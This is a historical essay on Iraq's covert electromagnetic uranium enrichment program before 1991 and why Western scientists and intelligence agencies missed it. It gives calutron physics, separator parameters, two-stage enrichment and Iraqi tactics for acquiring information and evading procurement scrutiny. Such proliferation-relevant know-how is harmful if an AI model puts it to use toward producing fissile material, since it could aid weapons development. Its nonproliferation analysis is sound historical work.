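# Why Iraq's electromagnetic isotope separation program escaped detection before 1991

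## What Iraq built and how electromagnetic separation works

Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) enriches uranium by bending a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field, so that the lighter and heavier atoms land in different places. The United States used it to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and abandoned it soon afterwards. Iraq secretly adopted the method in the 1980s. Its physicists developed machines at the Tuwaitha nuclear research center near Baghdad, and its engineers began installing larger ones at Tarmiya, an industrial plant on the Tigris about 45 km north of the capital. A twin plant at Ash Sharqat, farther north, was still under construction when the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991.

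The rest of the world learned the extent of this only after the war, from inspectors the UN Security Council sent under the cease-fire terms. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (July 1992), by Davis and Kay, two of those inspectors, estimated that the whole weapons effort had cost perhaps $5–10 billion over ten years and had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), by Albright, who also took part in the inspections, puts the enrichment work alone at more than $1 billion. The two figures don't really conflict, since the larger one covers the whole effort, including personnel, but the spread shows how rough they are.

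Davis and Kay considered the neglect of EMIS a major prewar intelligence error, and they blamed national agencies, international inspectors and independent experts. EMIS was neglected partly because nearly every specialist had dismissed the machines, for reasons that were sound for the United States in 1945 but much weaker for Iraq in 1981.

The fullest official account is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fourth consolidated report of the Director General* (1997), UN document S/1997/779. The agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. By 1997 its inspectors had six years of site visits and many Iraqi documents to draw on, so where older accounts give different figures, the IAEA's are usually more reliable.

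### Uranium-235 and the ways to enrich it

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a uranium bomb. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different masses, and they behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Uranium-238 is a little over 1% heavier than uranium-235.

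Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Low enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20% of it, and most power reactors run on 3–5%. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more. Bombs normally use about 90%, and Iraq aimed for 93%. The main methods are these:

- Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often.
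- A gas centrifuge spins the same gas in a fast cylinder, so that the heavier molecules drift toward the wall. It needs far less electricity than EMIS.
- Laser separation uses light of a wavelength that excites one isotope and not the other.
- Chemical enrichment repeats an exchange reaction in which the isotopes settle in very slightly unequal proportions.
- EMIS sorts ions with a magnet.

Iraq worked on all five methods at one time or another. A single pass through an EMIS machine gives a large gain in enrichment, while a diffusion barrier or a centrifuge gives a small one, so the plant has to repeat the step many times. But EMIS has low throughput because every atom of product has to travel through a vacuum in a thin beam.

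### Inside a calutron

A calutron, or separator, is one EMIS machine: a magnet, a vacuum chamber, ion sources and collectors. (Albright avoids the word "calutron" for the Iraqi machines because their magnets improved on the American ones. The Iraqis called them "Baghdadtrons".)

The feed is uranium tetrachloride, a solid salt. Parkins (2005), who worked on the wartime machines as a young physicist, describes how they processed it in *The Uranium Bomb, the Calutron, and the Space-Charge Problem*. Heaters warm a reservoir of the salt until it gives off vapor. The vapor drifts into a graphite box, where an electric arc from a hot tantalum filament knocks electrons off the uranium atoms, leaving positively charged ions that electric and magnetic fields can steer.

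A high voltage, about 35,000 volts in both the American and the Iraqi machines, then pulls the ions out through a narrow slit. An ion with mass *m* and charge *q* that crosses a voltage *V* gains the energy *qV*, whatever its mass, so its speed *v* follows from

*mv*²/2 = *qV*

The slit opens into a vacuum tank between the poles of a large electromagnet. A magnetic field of strength *B* pushes a moving ion sideways all the time and so bends its path into a circle. The radius *r* of that circle follows from

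*mv* = *qBr*

Eliminating the speed from the two equations gives

*r* = √(2*mV*/*q*) / *B*

At typical wartime values of 35,000 volts and 0.35 tesla, a singly charged uranium-238 ion follows a circle with a radius of about 1.2 m.

Voltage, charge and field are the same for both isotopes, so the radius depends only on the square root of the mass. The masses differ by 3 parts in 238, or 1.26%. The radii therefore differ by half of that, 0.63%, which at 1.2 m comes to about 7.6 mm. After half a turn each ion has crossed the full diameter of its circle and not just the radius, and this doubles the gap:

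1.2 m × 3/238 ≈ 15 mm

So after traveling nearly 4 m, the beam has split into two beams about a thumbnail's width apart. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) gives the same rule for the separation, radius times mass difference divided by mass, and a result of 12.6 mm for a radius of 1 m.

Fifteen millimeters of separation is enough only if each beam stays narrower than that, and two effects widen the beams. The first is that ions leave the slit at slightly different angles and do not all return to the same point. Erkman and colleagues estimate the resulting blur as roughly the radius of the ions' path times the square of the beam's half-angle (in radians), so separation fails once the half-angle exceeds 6.4 degrees. The radius cancels out of that condition, so a bigger magnet does not by itself allow a wider beam. The American designers reduced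 the problem with shaped iron sheets, called shims, that altered the field slightly and refocused stray ions.

The other obstacle is the beam's own charge. Positive ions repel one another, so a dense beam should spread apart unless something cancels that charge. Electrons do this in practice. The beam knocks them out of the trace of gas that always remains in the tank, and they stay trapped in the beam. Parkins calculates that if ion repulsion had set the limit, as it seemed to in 1941, collecting one kilogram of uranium-235 would have taken 1,000 separators more than five years of continuous operation. German and Japanese scientists considered the method during the war but abandoned it because they expected repulsion to limit the beam and missed the effect of the electrons. A good American separator eventually ran at about 400 times the supposed limit.

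The gas also contaminates the product, because a uranium-238 ion occasionally hits a gas molecule, loses energy, curves more tightly and ends up in the pocket meant for uranium-235. A stronger beam therefore gives a less pure product. Erkman and colleagues estimate that an industrial machine reaches only 10–20% enrichment in one pass. Two stages can overcome this limit. Large first-stage separators enrich natural uranium to somewhere below 20%, and smaller second-stage separators enrich that product to bomb grade.

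EMIS is a labor-intensive batch process that requires a great deal of chemistry between stages. The beams end in pockets, usually made of graphite. After each run (a good one lasted seven to ten days during the war), the crew stops the machine and removes the pockets, and chemists extract the uranium. Much of the feed never reaches a pocket and instead coats the inside of the tank. Workers have to wash it off and recover it, which matters most in the second stage, where the feed is already valuable. Chemists then turn the first-stage product back into tetrachloride for the second stage.

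Electromagnetic separation also needs many machines. Iraq's first-stage separator, the R120 (named for its 120 cm beam radius), had four ion sources. Albright calculates that one R120 working exactly as designed would collect about 2 kg of uranium a month in its pockets, of which only about 14 grams would be uranium-235.

### The American calutrons and why the United States dropped them

Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at the University of California developed the calutron from late 1941 and named it after the university. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, then built a calutron plant named Y-12 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Its engineers set the tanks on edge between magnet coils in oval "racetracks" of up to 96 tanks each. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent 15,000 tons of silver for the windings. At full capacity Y-12 had 1,152 tanks in nine production buildings and as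 many as 22,000 employees who were not scientists, almost none of whom knew what the plant made.

The first track started in early 1944. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil soon shorted the coils, and the manufacturer had to take them back for cleaning, which caused a four-month delay. Insulators failed in the improved machines that followed. But by the middle of 1945, Y-12 had produced enough enriched uranium for one bomb, helped by slightly enriched feed from another Oak Ridge plant.

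By then a gaseous diffusion plant was coming into operation, and Parkins writes that the change came because diffusion made enriched uranium much faster and at lower cost. The United States closed most of the calutrons after the war, but Oak Ridge kept some for decades to make small amounts of separated isotopes for medicine and research.

The government also published the technology in a series of research reports between 1949 and 1952, and began releasing a second batch of specialized reports in late 1955. According to Erkman and colleagues, officials believed that no country would ever use EMIS to produce weapon quantities. They also saw little reason for secrecy, since a calutron's magnets, vacuum pumps and ion sources were ordinary equipment in physics laboratories.

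This judgment was right about cost, but it applied to a state that wanted a large nuclear arsenal and could build any plant it liked. A state that wanted to produce one bomb's worth of uranium a year in secret had to consider more than cost.

### From Osirak to Tarmiya

Iraq had bought a research reactor from France in 1976. Iraq called it Tammuz-1, but it is better known as Osirak. Israel bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start, in the belief that Iraq meant to use it to make plutonium, the other bomb material. Iraq has always denied this.

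The head of the enrichment program, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was a physicist who had studied in Britain and worked for a time at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. Jafar told inspectors that the program could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack. He was probably partly right, because the formal decision came within months of the bombing. But this was also a convenient story for an Iraqi official, and Davis and Kay heard a note of "we hadn't cheated yet" in such conversations. Iraqi scientists were already assessing enrichment methods before the raid. Albright, relying on Iraqi documents and on Khidhir Hamza, a senior official who later left Iraq, dates work on subjects related to EMIS to the 1970s. The bombing seems to have led Iraq to turn its existing interest in enrichment into a funded program.

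In the second half of 1981 Iraqi scientists compared the methods and ranked EMIS first. Albright lists their reasons. The open literature described the process in detail, and the physics was manageable. Iraqi workshops could make the main parts of the prototypes, and export control lists did not cover the main equipment. The feed was fairly easy to produce and handle. Each separator worked independently, so the plant could keep running when one broke down. A calutron is also large and stationary, which suited inexperienced engineers better than a fast-spinning centrifuge rotor. The drawbacks were the long development time, the cost, the labor and the waste of uranium, and much the same objections had led the United States to abandon the method. Iraq accepted them because it had cheap electricity to spare and hoped that computer controls would replace part of the workforce.

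Gaseous diffusion ranked second. Iraq planned to use it mainly to supply LEU as feed for the calutrons. According to the IAEA, this feed could have more than tripled each EMIS plant's output. Iraq left centrifuges and lasers out of the first plan because they were harder to build and required export-controlled equipment. In 1987 Iraq gave up on making diffusion work on a large scale and moved that team to centrifuges, which became a second serious effort under separate management.

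EMIS work began at Tuwaitha in 1982, and the IAEA divides it into three overlapping phases. The first lasted until the end of 1987 and was basic research with small separators of 40 cm beam radius. Albright reports that these first separated uranium in January 1986. The second phase began in 1983 and produced one separator of 50 cm radius and three of 100 cm. These four ran until the war and made most of the little enriched material of any quality that the program produced.

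The design for the third phase, production, was complete by 1987. It called for two identical plants, each with 70 R120 separators to reach about 20% enrichment and 20 smaller R60 separators to reach 93%. Each plant was to produce 15 kg of HEU a year. The separators closely resembled those at Oak Ridge. The R120 had four beams with a radius of 120 cm, and the improved American first-stage machine had four with a radius of 4 feet (122 cm). The R60 had two beams with a radius of 60 cm, and the American second-stage machine had two with a radius of 2 feet. Anyone who had read the declassified reports would have recognized the layout, although Iraq's magnets and electronics were newer.

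| Separator | Site | Ion sources | Intended enrichment | State in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R40 | Tuwaitha | 1 | research only | two built |
| R50 | Tuwaitha | 1 | 18%, or 80% from enriched feed | one in use |
| R100 | Tuwaitha | 1 or 2 | 12% | three in use |
| R120 | Tarmiya | 4 | 18–20% | 8 of 70 partly running |
| R60 | Tarmiya | 2 | 93% | none of 20 installed |

Accounts from the first year of inspections are vaguer about the machines. Davis and Kay describe beam radii that grew from 500 to 1,000 mm but do not mention the production model's 1,200 mm radius.

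Iraq signed a contract for Tarmiya with a Yugoslav construction firm in April 1987, according to an Iraqi document that inspectors seized. Late that year it decided to build the copy at Ash Sharqat with only Iraqi labor, partly so that one plant might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other. Albright places Ash Sharqat about 200 km northwest of Baghdad. Davis and Kay wrote that it was 500 km from Tarmiya, which must be a mistake, since a site that far away in that direction would be in Turkey.

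At least on paper, Iraq decided to build a weapon only after it had decided to enrich uranium. Iraq dates the weapon decision to 1988, with the first bomb due in the summer of 1991.

The feed supply was ready well before the separators. A pilot unit at Tuwaitha made about 5,000 kg of uranium tetrachloride between 1988 and 1990. In February 1990 a much larger plant at Al Jesira, near Mosul, started up, ran for 72 hours, produced 1,200 kg and shut down for repairs. It never restarted. The IAEA notes that this makes sense given how few separators there were to feed, since even a completed Tarmiya plant would have used only 3,000 kg a year.

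### What existed when the war came

Iraq began installing separators at Tarmiya in early 1990 (Davis and Kay say January, Albright says February) and added roughly one a month. Eight R120 separators were in place by September. Iraq had planned to have 24 by December 1990 and all 70 by February 1993.

Iraq had begun work on a second group of 17 separators in July 1990, but the IAEA and Albright both say it had not finished installing any of them when the bombing started. Davis and Kay described them as "in assembly", which makes the plant sound further along than it was. Iraq began work on the first five R60 machines in November 1990 but had installed none of them, and it later said it had not yet made all the major parts. Ash Sharqat was about 80% built, and the IAEA found no sign that any EMIS equipment had ever arrived there.

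Even the eight finished separators ran only on and off. Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced a total of 685 grams of enriched uranium by 15 December 1990, when it stopped work there. The IAEA gives the average enrichment as 3%. Albright gives the same weight but an enrichment of 4%, and Davis and Kay, writing earlier, give about 600 grams at 4%. The separators at Tuwaitha had made another 640 grams at an average of 7.2%. These totals all rest on Iraqi declarations, but inspectors compared the Tuwaitha figures with monthly progress reports they had seized in Baghdad, and the two agreed reasonably well.

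Together that is about 1.3 kg of uranium containing about 70 grams of uranium-235, or half a percent of what one plant was meant to produce in a year. Anyone trying to detect the program therefore had no stockpile of bomb material to find, only whatever traces came from building the plants, buying parts for them, testing machines and employing thousands of people.

Iraq produced almost no HEU. Albright found 7.3 grams above 20% in the Iraqi records, with an average enrichment of 24%. A few hundredths of a gram reached just over 40%. All of it came from the R50 machine in 1989, when the operators sharpened the separation drastically and accepted a tiny yield. Hamza's explanation is that Jafar's program was far behind schedule and needed something to show its critics. The records fit this, since the HEU appears only in one short period. The IAEA concluded that Iraq made no more than a few grams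 of weapons-usable material, including plutonium, by its own processes.

The first inspectors probably overestimated how well the machines worked. Iraq told them in 1991 that the R100 separators had reached an "availability" of 35%, which they took to mean that the machines ran at their design output 35% of the time. Albright went through the progress reports and found that the Iraqis meant the share of a run during which a separator was collecting any uranium, however little. In November 1990, one of the best months at Tuwaitha, the three R100 machines began 26 runs. Twelve ended before any collection started because of short circuits in the ion sources and similar faults. The other 14 produced a total of 44 grams of uranium enriched to 6.5%.

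Tarmiya did worse. The IAEA puts its production at 20% of design in weight and 20% in enrichment, which it considers normal for a plant just starting up. Albright puts the output of its best month at about 5% of design. The two estimates nearly agree, because 20% of the design weight at 20% of the design enrichment contains about 4% of the planned uranium-235.

The inspectors differed on whether Iraq would have got the plant to work. Davis and Kay admired the engineering and thought the Iraqis had solved the relevant problems on the prototypes, though they did not claim to know that all 70 machines would have reached their design values. The IAEA lists the production of HEU by EMIS among the areas where Iraq was close to success or well on the way. Albright is more doubtful about the timing. The progress reports show the same faults month after month, especially in ion sources and vacuum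 parts, and adding separators would not have fixed them. But Albright, too, expects that Iraq would eventually have mastered the technology, because it is simple enough. Albright estimates that if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, and had used natural uranium as feed, it would have produced its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium in mid-1993 at the earliest, and probably a year or two later.

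## Iraqi questions to Western scientists about magnets and calutrons

In the spring of 1979, two years before Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi engineer came to CERN and asked detailed questions about a large magnet. André Gsponer, a young Swiss physicist working there, concluded that Iraq was looking into electromagnetic enrichment. He was probably right, but the visit was weaker evidence than he later claimed, and his conclusion never reached anyone who could check it.

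### The visit to CERN

*Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer and Hurni, 1995) gives the fullest account. Gsponer ran the data acquisition system of NA10, a CERN experiment that measured pairs of muons. His colleague Klaus Freudenreich, who was in charge of the experiment's magnet, told him that an Iraqi engineer had recently visited and wanted to know everything about the magnet, including how CERN had built it. The engineer said that Jafar had sent him.

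Freudenreich and Jafar had worked on the same CERN experiment earlier in the 1970s. Jafar had trained as a particle physicist at Birmingham and at Imperial College London, and between 1967 and 1976 he published 12 papers on experiments at the Birmingham accelerator and at CERN. He was back in Baghdad by 1975, and by 1979 he was vice chairman of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission and handled its dealings with the French over Osirak. EMIS uses magnets to steer beams, as particle physicists do, so it was the enrichment method closest to what Jafar already knew. *EMIS Procurement*, a 2003 web page in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) in Washington, cites this experience as part of the reason he later chose EMIS.

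The engineer said that such a magnet might store energy. This made little sense to the two physicists, because NA10's magnet was a conventional one. A coil of ordinary copper turns power into heat as long as the current flows, so a magnetic energy store needs a superconducting coil, which has no resistance.

NA10's magnet was about 4 m across and nearly 5 m long. Six iron wedges stood around a central axis like every other segment of an orange, and the particles flew through the gaps between them. The designer had aimed to magnetize as much air as possible with as little steel as possible. Gsponer knew that the oval racetracks at Y-12 had likewise saved steel and reduced magnetic losses. Shrinking such an oval as far as possible produces a ring of iron wedges separated by gaps, like NA10's magnet. The magnet had room for six calutron tanks, and the ion path of a wartime calutron would roughly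 fit into one of the gaps.

Gsponer concluded that the engineer was most probably seeking a magnet for isotope separation, and that Iraq might already be comparing designs for an industrial plant. He made the connection because he had been reading about the military uses of accelerators since coming across research on particle beam weapons in 1978. Freudenreich, who knew the magnet much better, had noticed that the explanation was odd. But the physicist in charge of the magnet later told a journalist that the visit had no particular significance, because the engineer had learned only what was in the public literature. He didn't think the engineer had seen the original drawings or learned of CERN's special manufacturing processes.

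### What Gsponer did with his conclusion

Gsponer left CERN in 1980 and helped found a small peace research institute in Geneva. Its first report was meant for the diplomats who would gather there that August to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a French draft dated 16 July 1980, the first chapter covered enrichment and ended with a paragraph on EMIS. According to the draft, the method was expensive, but many countries could manage it with ordinary laboratory technology. A plant would be hard to justify for civilian purposes and "very difficult to conceal". To illustrate the method's appeal, Gsponer noted that Iraq had recently shown "strong interest in the technology of large magnets".

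Gsponer showed the draft to several scientists and disarmament researchers and then cut the chapter, because the paper was too long and too technical, he had no reference for the remark about Iraq, and nobody had heard of him. He also feared that a published remark about calutrons might endanger him and his former colleagues. In April 1979 saboteurs had blown up reactor cores waiting near Toulon for shipment to Iraq, and in June 1980 someone had killed an Egyptian chemist whom Iraq had sent to France for training. Gsponer and Hurni attribute these attacks to Israel.

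So the delegations received a paper on accelerators and fusion, without the enrichment chapter. Three journals rejected even that version. In 1982 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* accepted a short commentary by Gsponer, sent him proofs and never printed it. He has wondered whether somebody censored it. But the only paragraph he considers sensitive enough to prompt censorship is about accelerators in general and mentions neither Iraq nor calutrons, so even if he is right, the censorship didn't suppress a warning about Iraq.

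The science journalist Suren Erkman made the story public in the *Journal de Genève* in April 1995. Only the unpublished draft of Gsponer's 1980 conference document named Iraq, though Erkman's article, which Erkman and colleagues reprint in English, gives the impression that the document itself did. Gsponer and Hurni state that Gsponer never explicitly mentioned Iraq in his publications before the Gulf War.

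A journal was a poor place for this information because editors want a source that readers can check, and Gsponer's source was a conversation with a colleague. An intelligence service or the IAEA could have filed the report and waited for a second one. Gsponer and Hurni do not describe contacting either about the visit. CERN received visitors of every nationality and shared its results with all of them, so a question about a magnet was not unusual there, and a physicist who found one suspicious had no obvious place to report it.

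### How much the visit proves

It is fairly certain that someone came from Iraq and asked about the magnet. Erkman interviewed Freudenreich as well as Gsponer, and Freudenreich disputed the visit's importance but not that it happened.

The details have grown over the years. The 1995 report describes one visit by one engineer. Gsponer (2001), in a sequel also titled *Iraq's calutrons*, writes that Iraqi engineers "repeatedly approached" Freudenreich. By 2008 the account refers to "a few" engineers, and a caption in the compilation by Erkman and colleagues presents NA10's magnet as an inspiration for Iraq's machines, although Gsponer and Hurni had found that Jafar settled on another design. Descriptions of Jafar's military service changed in a similar way. In 1995 Gsponer and Hurni wrote that he had been an officer in the Iraqi army but that nothing followed from this, since service was compulsory.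 In 2001 Gsponer called him a "high-ranking" officer and used this as evidence that he had military connections while at CERN.

The best evidence is therefore Gsponer's unpublished draft of July 1980, which mentions Iraq and electromagnetic enrichment in the same paragraph. It was written almost a year before the bombing of Osirak and eleven years before the discovery of the calutrons. The evidence is still thin, because the passage is known from Gsponer's own later quotation and reports an interest in magnets, which he had interpreted as an interest in calutrons.

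Senior people at CERN rejected the interpretation when the article appeared. The director general, Christopher Llewellyn Smith, pointed out that Iraq had ended up with different magnets and that the engineer had been given public information. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate who had worked at CERN for decades, wrote that magnets of this type were "of no conceivable interest for calutrons" and that Gsponer had invented the connection. His claim about calutrons is too strong, because according to Gsponer and Hurni, a Russian separator at the weapons laboratory Arzamas-16 uses a field of the same form as NA10's, one that weakens in proportion to the distance from the axis. Isaac Chavet, who had led Israel's work on electromagnetic separators, raised a more useful objection. He admired the magnet but thought it would be very difficult to adapt, and awkward and expensive to run as a battery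 of separators. He thought the closed loop used at Oak Ridge, or Iraq's modification of it, was still the best layout.

Chavet's point is a good reason not to build calutrons this way, but it does little to explain why the engineer asked, since people comparing designs also look at ones they will reject. Gsponer tried to settle the matter in January 1996 by writing to Jafar, whose mail had to go through the IAEA. He asked whether Iraq had considered a magnet like NA10's and why it had chosen another. Maurizio Zifferero, the head of the IAEA team for Iraq, declined to help because most of Gsponer's technical questions might give Iraqi engineers new ideas.

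Gsponer and Hurni also argue that the visit disproves the usual chronology, in which the calutron program began after the bombing of Osirak. This is true only if the program is counted from Iraq's first interest in the method. Jafar's manuscript also dates the choice of EMIS to late 1981, which is compatible with earlier interest in magnets. The engineer gave Jafar's name, which would have been careless if a secret program had already existed.

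An analyst who heard all this in 1979 could fairly have concluded that a senior Iraqi nuclear official wanted to know how to build a large conventional magnet, and that his envoy had given a poor reason for asking. Calutrons were a good explanation, but so was ordinary physics, given Jafar's career. There was no plant to find, and work on separators at Tuwaitha was still three years away. The sensible response would have been to add EMIS to the list of methods Iraq might try and to look at later Iraqi requests with that in mind.

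### The search for American know-how

Iraq made many such requests to Western scientists. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from Hamza, whom ISIS interviewed three times for a study commissioned by the US Department of Energy. Albright and O'Neill (1999) warn in *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* that his draft was deficient, that the interviews were inconsistent in places, and that he did not respond when they raised these problems. His stories are plausible, but many have no second witness.

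Hamza's account supports Gsponer on one point. He said that Jafar brought CERN's library of magnet design programs home in 1974, and that people Iraq later sent back to CERN returned with more tapes. The programs ran on a different make of computer, so the Iraqis had to rewrite parts of them. Iraq also joined a software library in Belfast for a couple of thousand dollars a year and bought design packages from a Swedish and a German company. According to Hamza, Jafar thought that Iraq could design an EMIS magnet with both packages but not with either one alone.

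In the mid-1970s Hamza visited Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. As an Iraqi he could get in only if an American company sponsored him, and NEC, from which Iraq was trying to buy an accelerator, did so. Once inside he could talk to anyone. He asked which ion sources gave a high current with heavy elements such as uranium, because doubling a calutron's current doubles its output. Nothing he heard was classified. He also learned how to explain his interest when people asked. Accelerator research was moving to heavier ions at the time, so a request for such sources looked like normal physics.

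By 1984 Iraq needed technical details, so an agent named Saleh borrowed a student's identity card at the University of Wisconsin and photocopied about 300 reports on magnets, ion sources, vacuum technology, leak detection and diffusion barriers. Hamza said the Iraqis had picked Wisconsin because its library was good and had less security than MIT or the Library of Congress, and because nobody checked the photograph on a reader's card if the reader wasn't borrowing anything. For other requests, the head of the Iraqi commission split Hamza's lists among several ministries so that related items would not lead back to the nuclear program.

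The old American reports solved at least one practical problem. Iraqi engineers could not stop sparks from jumping between high-voltage equipment and the ground until someone read that the Manhattan Project had laid a grounding net under its building, so they put one under Tarmiya. Hamza is less positive about these reports in his written draft than in his interviews, and describes them there as too general to remove some of the bottlenecks.

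Imad Khadduri, who organized the program's technical documents, tells a similar story about 1987. Hanley (2003) reports in *Atoms for Peace by US gave nuclear key to Iraq* that Khadduri searched the locked storerooms of the library at Tuwaitha and found a dusty box of Manhattan Project books. The United States had given them to Iraq in 1956 under Atoms for Peace, its program for spreading civilian nuclear technology. The literature referred to 164 patents on calutrons. Khadduri sent an Iraqi diplomat lists of 20 or 30 patents that included a couple on calutrons, and Iraqi students in Geneva collected the copies from the World Intellectual Property Organization. This can't have been the origin of the Iraqi machines, as the article makes it sound, because a separator at Tuwaitha had already worked in 1986. The patents may have helped with the details of the large separators.

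Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks reports that severe technical problems led Iraq to also seek classified information about the American EMIS program, but it does not report that Iraq obtained any. The only possibly classified American documents in Hamza's account were about barriers for gaseous diffusion. He remembered many fakes and a handful that looked useful, some of them with classification stamps. Iraq seems to have managed with published American material for its calutrons, and copying published reports leaves very little for an intelligence service to notice.

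### Other people who knew a part

The head of IONEX, which sold Iraq high-voltage ion sources in the late 1970s, was more suspicious than most. According to Hamza, he had heard that Iraq might want a bomb and went to Baghdad to ask about its large order. The physics department was too frightened to see him, so he held up the order. He later found Hamza at a conference in Trieste and asked again. Hamza said the sources were for ion implantation, in which a beam drives atoms into the surface of a material, and agreed to be quoted. This explanation was more plausible than energy storage because such sources are used for ion implantation. Iraq then received the sources. Hamza told Albright and O'Neill that there was "no EMIS then" and that Iraq had wanted to gain experience.

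In 1982 Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist, visited Iraq and brought back a request from Jafar to borrow separated isotopes of rare-earth elements from Oak Ridge for neutron experiments. Wilson thought the isotopes were useless for a bomb and saw the loan as an opportunity, because an American scientist could have accompanied them and reported to an intelligence agency. The US government refused because, in Wilson's view, no official wanted to appear to help Iraq. Gsponer suspects that Jafar really wanted a link with Oak Ridge, where a few wartime calutrons were still running. This is a guess, but the request came the year EMIS work began at Tuwaitha, and a visiting physicist might have noticed signs of it.

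American specialists concluded in unpublished studies from the late 1970s that a country with a secret weapons program could use calutrons to turn LEU into HEU, which is what Iraq later hoped to do. They had no evidence about Iraq itself. Paul Persiani of Argonne described the studies in a 1992 paper. Robert Mozley, a physicist at Stanford, told Gsponer that Persiani's warnings had been no more successful than Gsponer's own. The American specialists behind the studies would have understood why the questions at CERN mattered, but there is no sign that they heard about them.

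Gsponer and Hurni find it hard to believe that so few people knew, and they suspect that Western governments had understood the program for years and let it continue. They offer no document showing this, and their argument rests mainly on the program's size. Mozley did not share the suspicion and blamed publishers' reluctance to accept new ideas from people who are not famous. Gsponer's own reaction in 1990 also counts against their suspicion. When he heard on the radio that Iraq might be building a bomb, he did not think it could have got far, because he assumed the world would have known long before.

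## What American intelligence expected Iraq to do, 1979 to 1990

American intelligence agencies suspected as early as 1979 that Iraq wanted to be able to build nuclear weapons, and by 1990 they thought it probably had a weapons program. Their estimates of when it might succeed were fairly good. But they seem to have missed the method Iraq was relying on, electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). Four declassified assessments from these years mention reactors, diverted fuel, centrifuges and lasers as possible sources of bomb material, but never mention EMIS in their released text.

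### Four assessments

In October 1979, a few months after the Iraqi engineer's visit to CERN, analysts from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency finished a joint memorandum, *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options*. They had no hard evidence that Iraq had decided to acquire nuclear weapons, but they believed it had at least decided to put itself in a position to build them. They warned that their evidence was fragmentary and their judgments largely speculative.

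American intelligence analysts thought Iraq's biggest technical problem would be getting enough HEU or plutonium, and they saw four ways to solve it. Iraq could divert the HEU fuel that France was to supply for Osirak and a smaller reactor, make its own material, divert plutonium from a future nuclear power program, or obtain material from abroad. The French fuel was the most immediate concern. The first loads for the two reactors would total about 23 kg of HEU, which might give Iraq a bomb as early as 1981, though 1983 or 1984 was more likely. But Iraq could not take the fuel without ending safeguards or conspicuously violating them.

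The analysts considered two ways Iraq might make its own fissile material, a reactor for producing plutonium and a centrifuge plant. They thought it very unlikely that Iraq could build either before the late 1980s, and they did not expect Pakistani help with centrifuges to bring results any sooner. They had also noticed Iraqi scientists studying laser separation in Italy and West Germany.

Parts of the memorandum look very good in hindsight. The analysts expected Iraq to prefer a covert, unhurried effort that might produce several usable warheads before anyone uncovered it. An annex describes Jafar as Iraq's best-trained nuclear physicist. According to the CIA, he had done weapons-related research, possibly no more than feasibility studies, and had permission to assemble a staff of nuclear engineers. But the annex gives his background as several years in the French nuclear establishment.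 His published work came from accelerator experiments at Birmingham and CERN, where physicists steer beams with large magnets. An analyst who knew this would have had at least some reason to add EMIS to the list.

In June 1983, two years after Israel bombed Osirak and about a year after EMIS work began at Tuwaitha, the CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. It judged that without much more foreign help, Iraq could not produce material for a weapon before the 1990s, and that even then it would need someone to sell it a large reactor fairly soon. The analysts thought only three routes had any chance, all of which would make plutonium: rebuilding Osirak, building another research reactor, or building a production or power reactor.

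The released text mentions only one enrichment method, laser separation. The CIA suspected that Iraq was interested in it because Iraq was trying to buy lasers and had approached the Italians about the technique. But the agency doubted that the method could supply bomb material in the foreseeable future, which was sensible, since nobody had yet made laser enrichment work on an industrial scale.

The analysts were less successful at judging how Iraq would respond to the Israeli raid. They kept looking for a replacement reactor, and suggested that Iraq might favor a power reactor because Israel would face stronger censure for bombing a civilian plant. Iraq's leaders had instead turned to enrichment. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* notes that Iraq was now paying more attention to secrecy. But the analysts doubted that Iraq could keep a clandestine reactor secret for long, given the number of people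 and amount of material involved, though Iraq later hid the purpose of a much bigger project for years.

In mid-1983, though, there was little to find. The EMIS program consisted of laboratory work with small separators, which did not separate any uranium until January 1986.

By 1989 the Pentagon's analysts had become more confident that a program existed. In the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iraqi Military Developments Through 1992*, they wrote that they believed Iraq had a nuclear weapons research and development program but was unlikely to produce a device before the mid to late 1990s, because it lacked both the expertise and a ready supply of bomb material. In the released text, they do not say how they expected Iraq to obtain that material.

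The last of the four, the CIA's *Iraqi Ballistic Missile Developments*, appeared in July 1990, a few weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait. It covers the nuclear program mostly in a short inset, so it probably omits some of what the agency thought. The analysts used information up to 29 May, by which time Iraq had been installing separators at Tarmiya for several months. They had not identified a formal, coordinated weapons program, but they thought Iraq's activities, above all its covert buying, strongly suggested one. They judged that Iraq could probably develop a nuclear weapon by the late 1990s if it secretly obtained foreign technology or help.

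CIA analysts had also noticed that Iraq, though still interested in extracting plutonium from reactor fuel, now seemed to be concentrating on uranium enrichment. They apparently thought that Iraq was at least five years from producing enriched uranium even on a small scale, although this reading joins two pieces of text that deleted lines may separate. If that is what they meant, they were wrong, because the separators at Tuwaitha had been making small amounts since 1986.

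### What the deletions leave open

The government has removed passages from all four papers, so the absence of EMIS from the released text is weaker evidence than it seems. The evidence is strongest in the two older papers. The 1979 paper lists the routes in both its summary and its main text, and the only plants it considers for making bomb material inside Iraq are reactors and centrifuges. The 1983 assessment explicitly states which routes had any chance. Whole pages of it are blank. One of them could discuss calutrons, but it could hardly describe them as promising without contradicting the released text.

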